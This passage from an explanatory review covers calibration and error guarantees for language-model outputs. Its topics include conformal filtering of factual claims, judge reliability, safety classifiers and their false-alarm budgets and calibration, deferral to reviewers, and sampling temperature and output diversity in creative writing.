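This guarantee, like those for document filtering, holds only relative to a judge's labels, and the judge may be wrong about which claims are true. Rehman and Yeh state that the method assumes correct labels.

Most of the newer tests use a language model as the judge, because checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive. Chen and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5 nano, with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The judge agreed with one student on 76.5 percent of the claims and with the other on 77 percent, while the students agreed with each other on 73 percent. These rates are similar, but they don't show that the judge or either student was reliable.

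Small errors by the judge add up in a long text. Suppose filtered texts contain ten claims each, and 2 percent of the claims that the judge accepts are false. If these errors are independent, only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent of the texts that the judge passes are free of false claims. A nominal 90 percent guarantee would then hold for only about 74 percent of texts. If the judge instead rejects true claims, the threshold rises and the system deletes more than necessary.

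Judges can also distort comparisons between models. In both studies by Rehman and Yeh, each model labelled its own claims. Without filtering, GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same share of fully supported answers on the Google queries, about 65 percent. GPT-6 Luna may have written better answers but judged them more strictly.

A developer can reduce this problem by having people label the calibration texts. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 answers per task themselves, which shows that a modest number is enough to start. However, people will also disagree about some claims.

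### Claims that depend on other claims

Claims in one text are often true or false together. This doesn't affect the conformal proof, because each text contributes only one number to the calibration. However, deleting a claim can leave another claim that depends on it without support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which the step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²" and loses its support if that equation is deleted.

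Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, proposed a stricter standard for such texts. Every remaining claim must follow from the claims before it, the question or accepted knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model which claims depend on which others, and record the answers as a graph.
2. For each possible threshold, delete the low-scoring claims and every claim that depends on a deleted one.
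3. For each calibration text, find the point at which loosening the threshold first lets in an error or an unsupported step.
4. Choose the threshold for new texts from these points, using the usual conformal rank.

On competition mathematics problems, this approach met a 90 percent target while keeping close to 80 percent of the claims. The original method missed its targets under the stricter standard. However, at the 90 percent target, only 64 percent of the error-free texts contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original method.

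Filtered text can also help the model on a second attempt. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT a solution filtered by their method and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28 to 10 percent at a 95 percent target. With solutions filtered by the original method, it fell only to 26 percent. At a 90 percent target, the error rate was 11 percent with their method and 17 percent with the original.

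The dependency graph is the weak point. GPT-4o struggled to produce one for long solutions with many claims. For biographies, Rubin-Toles and colleagues found the graphs nonsensical, with circular dependencies between claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. A poor graph doesn't by itself invalidate the guarantee if people judge the filtered calibration texts directly, but it can cause unnecessary deletions.

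### True claims that mislead

Removing a claim can still make a biography worse, as two of Mohri and Hashimoto's own examples show. GPT-4 answered a request about "John Estes" with a list of four people of that name and a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered text described only a blues guitarist, so a user who wanted the politician of that name would not learn that the request was ambiguous. In the other example, the filter removed the sentence that named an Indian para-athlete's condition but kept the statement that he pursued sport "despite his condition".

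An omission could do more harm in a medical text. Suppose an explanation gives the usual dose of a painkiller and then warns people with kidney disease not to take it. If the warning is removed because it scores below the threshold, the remaining text may contain no false claims and still lead a patient with kidney disease to take the drug. The text would still count as a success under the guarantee, which covers only false claims.

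Chen and colleagues measure usefulness by checking whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. This check would detect a biography reduced to a name, but it could miss the deleted warning if the question was only about the dose. A developer could exempt warnings from deletion, but a false warning would then survive and the guarantee would no longer cover the whole text. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would preserve the context, but readers would see the false claims too, and the guarantee would apply only to the unmarked claims.

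## Creative writing and guardrails without a correct answer

A bakery slogan has no true value to compare it with, so it can't be 10 percent off, and two excellent slogans may not share a word. A user who asks for ten slogans usually wants them all to be different, but if a system gave ten different birth years for the same botanist, at least nine would be wrong.

Open-ended requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and found 26,070 that allow many good answers and 8,817 that don't.

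Split conformal prediction needs measured errors to sort, and creative writing has no reference answer to measure them against. A guardrail can still check whether the text may be released, based on whether it has the required format, copies existing work or breaks a content policy, but readers have to judge whether it is good.

Format is easy to check. A program can count the words in a story, and the system can try again until there are 300, so the error limit for length can be zero.

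Copying is harder to define. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested measures including the Creativity Index, which searches about 1.4 trillion tokens of existing text for matching runs of words. For each run length from 5 to 12, the index takes the share of words that lie outside any match at least that long, then adds the eight shares. If the only match in a 20-word verse is a run of eight words, the share is 60 percent for lengths 5 to 8 and 100 percent for lengths 9 to 12, so the index is 6.4 out of 8. A developer could set a minimum index or a longest permitted match, but stock phrases also match, and a match doesn't show whether anyone broke the law. A high index doesn't indicate merit either. Across 200 short stories, its correlation with people's ratings of creativity was only 0.07.

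### From a written policy to a score

A content policy is a provider's list of what its system must not produce, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A safety classifier is a model that applies the policy to more texts than people could read:

1. People read sample texts and label each one as breaking the policy or not.
2. A developer trains the classifier to predict those labels.
3. For a new text, the classifier returns a score, usually the probability that the text breaks the policy.
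4. The system blocks the text, or sends it to a reviewer, if the score reaches a threshold.

ResponseGuard, which Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, developed, reads the request, the response and any image in a single pass and returns one probability. LLaDA-Guard, from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, works less directly. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them when told that the text is safe, then when told that it is unsafe. The score is

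score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, a score of 2 means an 88 percent chance that the text is unsafe. But if only 1 percent of the stories on a writing site break the policy, the same score means a chance of about 7 percent. The change in disease rates between hospitals distorted risks in the same way. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe and still overestimate the risk in ordinary use.

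A calibrated guardrail score estimates only the probability that a text breaks the policy. Among stories that score 0.02, about 2 in 100 should break it. The score doesn't measure quality or factual accuracy, so a bad sonnet and a great one can both score 0.02, as can a paragraph that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Calibration also depends on labels made under a particular policy, so if the provider rewrites that policy, old scores may no longer match the new rules.

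### A false-alarm budget in place of a tolerance

A policy violation has no natural size, so the error limit only restricts how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier makes a false alarm when it flags a permitted text and a miss when it passes a prohibited one. Providers often cap false alarms, say at 1 percent of permitted texts, and then catch as many violations as that cap allows.

The rank argument from conformal prediction can set the threshold. Suppose a developer scores 999 permitted stories. The required rank is 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990, so the system flags only stories that score above the 990th smallest score. A new permitted story then has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided it is exchangeable with the 999. A threshold set on bedtime stories could have a false alarm rate many times higher than 1 percent on murder mysteries.

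A classifier can stay within its false-alarm budget and still be wrong about most of the stories it flags. If a site receives 100,000 stories and 1,000 break the policy, a 1 percent budget allows 990 false alarms among the other 99,000. At 80 percent recall, the classifier also catches 800 violations, so more than half of the stories it flags comply with the policy. A provider that blocks every flagged story should at least let authors appeal.

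Some classifiers can't meet a small budget without missing most violations. Na compared ResponseGuard with a reasoning classifier that writes out an argument before its verdict. On responses, their F1 scores were nearly the same, 77.3 percent for ResponseGuard and 76.6 percent for the reasoning classifier, but ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict and the reasoning classifier took about 10 seconds. On requests, the reasoning classifier had a higher F1 score, 78.7 percent against 75.9 percent.

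Their scores were much less alike. ResponseGuard's expected calibration error was 4.3 percent, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.5 percent. The reasoning classifier put 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1 percent.

Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of violations and 10 percent of permitted texts score exactly 1, the maximum. Flagging every text with that score produces ten times as many false alarms as the budget allows, and the threshold can't be raised any further. Flagging a random tenth of them would meet the budget but catch only 8 percent of violations. Na tested only one reasoning classifier, so the result may not apply to others, but any developer can check for the fault with a histogram of the scores.

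### Checking a story while the model writes it

Because ResponseGuard is fast, it can check a response after every sentence and stop the model partway through. In Na's test it interrupted 95 percent of harmful responses before they finished, typically after 7 percent of the text. At the threshold of 0.5 it also interrupted 28.5 percent of harmless ones.

Checking a story repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless 40-sentence story would have a 33 percent chance of being interrupted. The real figure would be lower because successive checks read mostly the same text, but it could still exceed the limit set for each check. To limit false alarms per story, the developer can record the highest score that each permitted calibration story reaches at any point and apply the rank rule to those maxima. This produces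 a higher threshold, which lets more violations continue for longer.

### Confident errors and alarming words

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other safety classifiers. Averaged over seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 8.75 percent, compared with 13.84 percent for the largest version of Qwen3Guard, which was slightly better at ranking texts by risk. LLaDA-Guard also had a low rate of errors made with more than 90 percent confidence, while Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher. Such errors are especially troublesome because a rule that sends doubtful cases to a reviewer won't catch them.

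LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 1.9 percent on one set and 16 percent on another, so a provider can't assume that the average error applies to its own users. LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation than a classifier that predicts a label directly, because it scores each text under both labels and, by default, with three random choices of hidden words.

Fiction is full of knives, poison and threats, so false alarms triggered by dangerous-sounding words are a particular problem. One test set contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard allowed 88 percent of them, Qwen3Guard 80 percent and WildGuard, another strong classifier, 77 percent. The largest ShieldGemma model allowed 98 percent, but it also missed so many real violations that its average F1 score on the other sets was only 36 percent. These figures all use a threshold of 0.5. At that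 threshold, LLaDA-Guard wrongly flags 12 percent of requests like these, which is twelve times what a 1 percent budget would allow.

A lurid request can also make a classifier more likely to flag a mild response. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Results hardly changed for two classifiers that use a separate template for judging responses. This kind of classifier would better serve a novelist who asks for a brutal scene and gets a restrained one.

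Besides blocking flagged requests, Lek and colleagues tried rewriting them automatically. A request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became one about understanding the concept of the universe. The new request is harmless but no longer what the writer wanted, and a safety score doesn't measure that loss.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

Selective prediction also works for safety classifiers, with a person or a stronger model deciding the withheld cases. When Na withheld the half of ResponseGuard's decisions with the lowest confidence, the error rate fell from 17.2 percent overall to 5.5 percent on the remaining half. This implies an error rate of about 29 percent on the withheld half, so the classifier was less confident on the harder cases.

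The amount of review work is harder to predict when the texts change. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single request, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The training penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the classifier decided at least 80 percent of familiar cases by itself, then applied the same threshold to three new test sets.

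| Share of cases decided automatically | With calibration training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of agent actions | 73% | 34% |
| Policy compliance | 78% | 42% |
| User-defined policies | 76% | 41% |

Calibration training made the review workload more predictable. A provider with enough reviewers for 2,000 of every 10,000 cases would receive 2,200 to 2,700 with the training and 5,800 to 6,600 without it. However, the automatic decisions had higher F1 scores without the training (80 to 88 percent, compared with 67 to 82 percent), because that version decided only the easiest cases automatically.

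Temperature scaling was less effective on these new formats, leaving an average calibration error of 18.5 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for UniGuard's own training. Pham and colleagues did not test fiction. A short story is another format, so a provider would have to measure both numbers again.

### Temperature and variety

A user can measure how much ten slogans differ from one another, even though there is no correct slogan to compare them with. The usual way to control this variety is the sampling temperature. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, settings of about 0.1 to 0.5 give repetitive, conservative text with high factual accuracy, and higher settings give more variety but less reliable facts.

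The effect of temperature depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities already are. If a model gives one possible next word 80 percent and another 20 percent, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raises the less likely word to 28 percent. If they start at 98 and 2 percent, the less likely word rises only to 7 percent.

This may be why temperature has little effect on many current models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that raising it added little diversity or novelty, while varying the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) added more. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared three training stages of one small model. When the model had been trained only on example answers, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made its stories noticeably less alike. Temperature had little effect after the model was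 trained on preferences.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended queries and sampled 50 responses per model to each query, at a temperature of 1.0. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Near-copies score close to 1, and responses to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of model-query pairs, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a self-help page. For a metaphor about time, they found two main clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

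Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that responses to unrelated queries are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible metaphors about time share a subject, a length and a style. They instead measured pairs that answer the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times the new baseline, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated responses as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

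The metaphors were more concentrated than two clusters would imply. Of the responses the original researchers collected from 43 models, 90 percent compared time to a river and only 3 percent to a weaver. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but abandoned the sample because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

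D K and Hatzel do compare model-written stories with human ones. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with stories people had posted there between 2014 and 2024, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts.

The task in each comparison was to choose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When a person had written the reference, another person's story beat a model's only 31 percent of the time. When a model had written it, a second story by the same model usually won 80 to 90 percent of the time. When the reference and one candidate came from different models, a person's story won at most 17 percent of the time, so the similarity isn't limited to stories by the same model. A program made most of these judgements. In 100 trial comparisons, it agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with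 each other 86 percent of the time.

The remedies have had mixed results. In D K and Hatzel's test, showing models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible reduced repetition only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery greatly increased the spread of the embeddings. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

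A developer could add a guardrail for variety that discards any slogan whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.8. This filter would treat 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas as duplicates, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements. It also needs a limit on its false-alarm rate, and people have to label which pairs repeat an idea.

### When readers disagree about quality

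Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the readers of a poem rate it 1 and half rate it 5, an automatic judge that predicts 3 matches the average, even though no reader gave the poem a 3.

Automatic judges matched the average ratings less well when raters disagreed about a response or when the responses were similar in quality. Part of this drop is expected, because chance accounts for more of the difference between texts with nearly equal average ratings, and even a second panel of people would match the first less closely. The result is still a concern for developers who train models on such scores, because a judge may consistently reward one of two responses that people like equally.

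Tutone and colleagues found a more basic fault when they had people and a language model judge 100 stories by people and 100 by five AI models, without revealing who wrote them. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so a guardrail that released only stories with full marks would release all the AI stories. On the human stories, the judge's ratings of surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). The researchers tested only one judge model, and others may do better.

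Experts don't provide a firm standard either. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a creative writing test on which expert agreement was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a scale for psychological depth, a different measure of agreement reached 0.72, so some qualities are easier to agree on than others. The survey also reports that automatic judges are fairly good at ranking story-writing systems but weak at judging individual stories. A developer could reasonably use an automatic judge to choose between two models, but not to decide whether to release a particular story.

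### A short story with a real dose

A user might ask for a 300-word story in which a nurse tells a patient how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. Although the characters are invented, the drug is real, and a reader may remember the dose.

| Part of the story | Possible fault | Guardrail | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Too many words | Word count, then another attempt | No error |
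| Long phrases | Copied from a published story | Text search | Longest permitted match |
| Whole text | Breach of content policy | Safety classifier, with review of doubtful cases | False-alarm budget |
| Dose and warnings | Wrong number or missing caution | Comparison with a medicines reference | No error in the number |
| Plot and dialogue | Dull or derivative | The reader's judgement | None set in advance |

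The safety classifier can't replace the dose check. A gentle story with the wrong dose may get a very low score, and that score may be perfectly calibrated, because few texts like it break the policy. Claim deletion suits a factual biography, but it would remove a story's invented details, such as the nurse's grey eyes, because no source supports them.

The system therefore has to pick out the claims a reader could act on, and it can make mistakes in doing so. If it recognises 95 percent of real doses in stories, and the comparison then catches 98 percent of the wrong ones, about 7 in 100 wrong doses still get through. In a crime story, a character may give the wrong dose on purpose, and correcting it would ruin the plot. The system could instead leave out the number or add a note after the story.

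Using a single temperature for the whole text is also a problem, because raising it might improve the prose but makes factual errors more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the right dose and 10 percent to one wrong dose. The wrong dose's probability rises to 19 percent at 1.5 and falls to about 1 percent at 0.5. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* explains that models have no explicit way to tell whether they are uncertain because they lack knowledge or because many continuations are good, so the sampling method can't adjust itself. It is safer to write the story first and then insert the dose from the reference.

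### Is there a sharp line?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI* advises managers to first ask whether they have a prediction problem or a generation problem. A generation problem is one where the output is text, images, video or music. In a prediction problem, the system predicts a number or chooses from a fixed set of categories.

Clearly separating tasks that have a correct answer from those that don't helps guardrail developers determine whether labelled answers can exist and whether an interval or a coverage guarantee makes sense. It also discourages the dangerous mistake of reading "98 percent safe" next to a medical story as 98 percent correct.

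The form of the output is a poor guide to whether it can be checked for errors. A biography and a poem are both text, but only the biography has facts to check throughout. Molecule design falls between the two, because a chemist wants many different candidates and a program can test whether each is valid. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 increased diversity without reducing validity, while higher temperatures led to more broken constraints. A developer can therefore set a limit on invalid molecules and find by experiment the temperature that gives the most variety within that limit.

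The guardrails for creative work also depend on prediction. Whether a story breaks a policy is a yes-or-no question with human labels, so calibration, thresholds and deferral apply as they do to a diagnosis. Some policies, such as a ban on dangerous medical misinformation, also require the classifier to judge facts.

Users' requests also don't fall neatly into separate categories. Jiang and colleagues allowed a query to belong to several, and 58 percent of the open-ended queries asked for creative content while 24 percent asked for an explanation of a concept. Distinguishing between individual properties of a text works better than distinguishing between kinds of request. In the nurse's story, for example, the dose has a right answer even though her manner of speaking doesn't.
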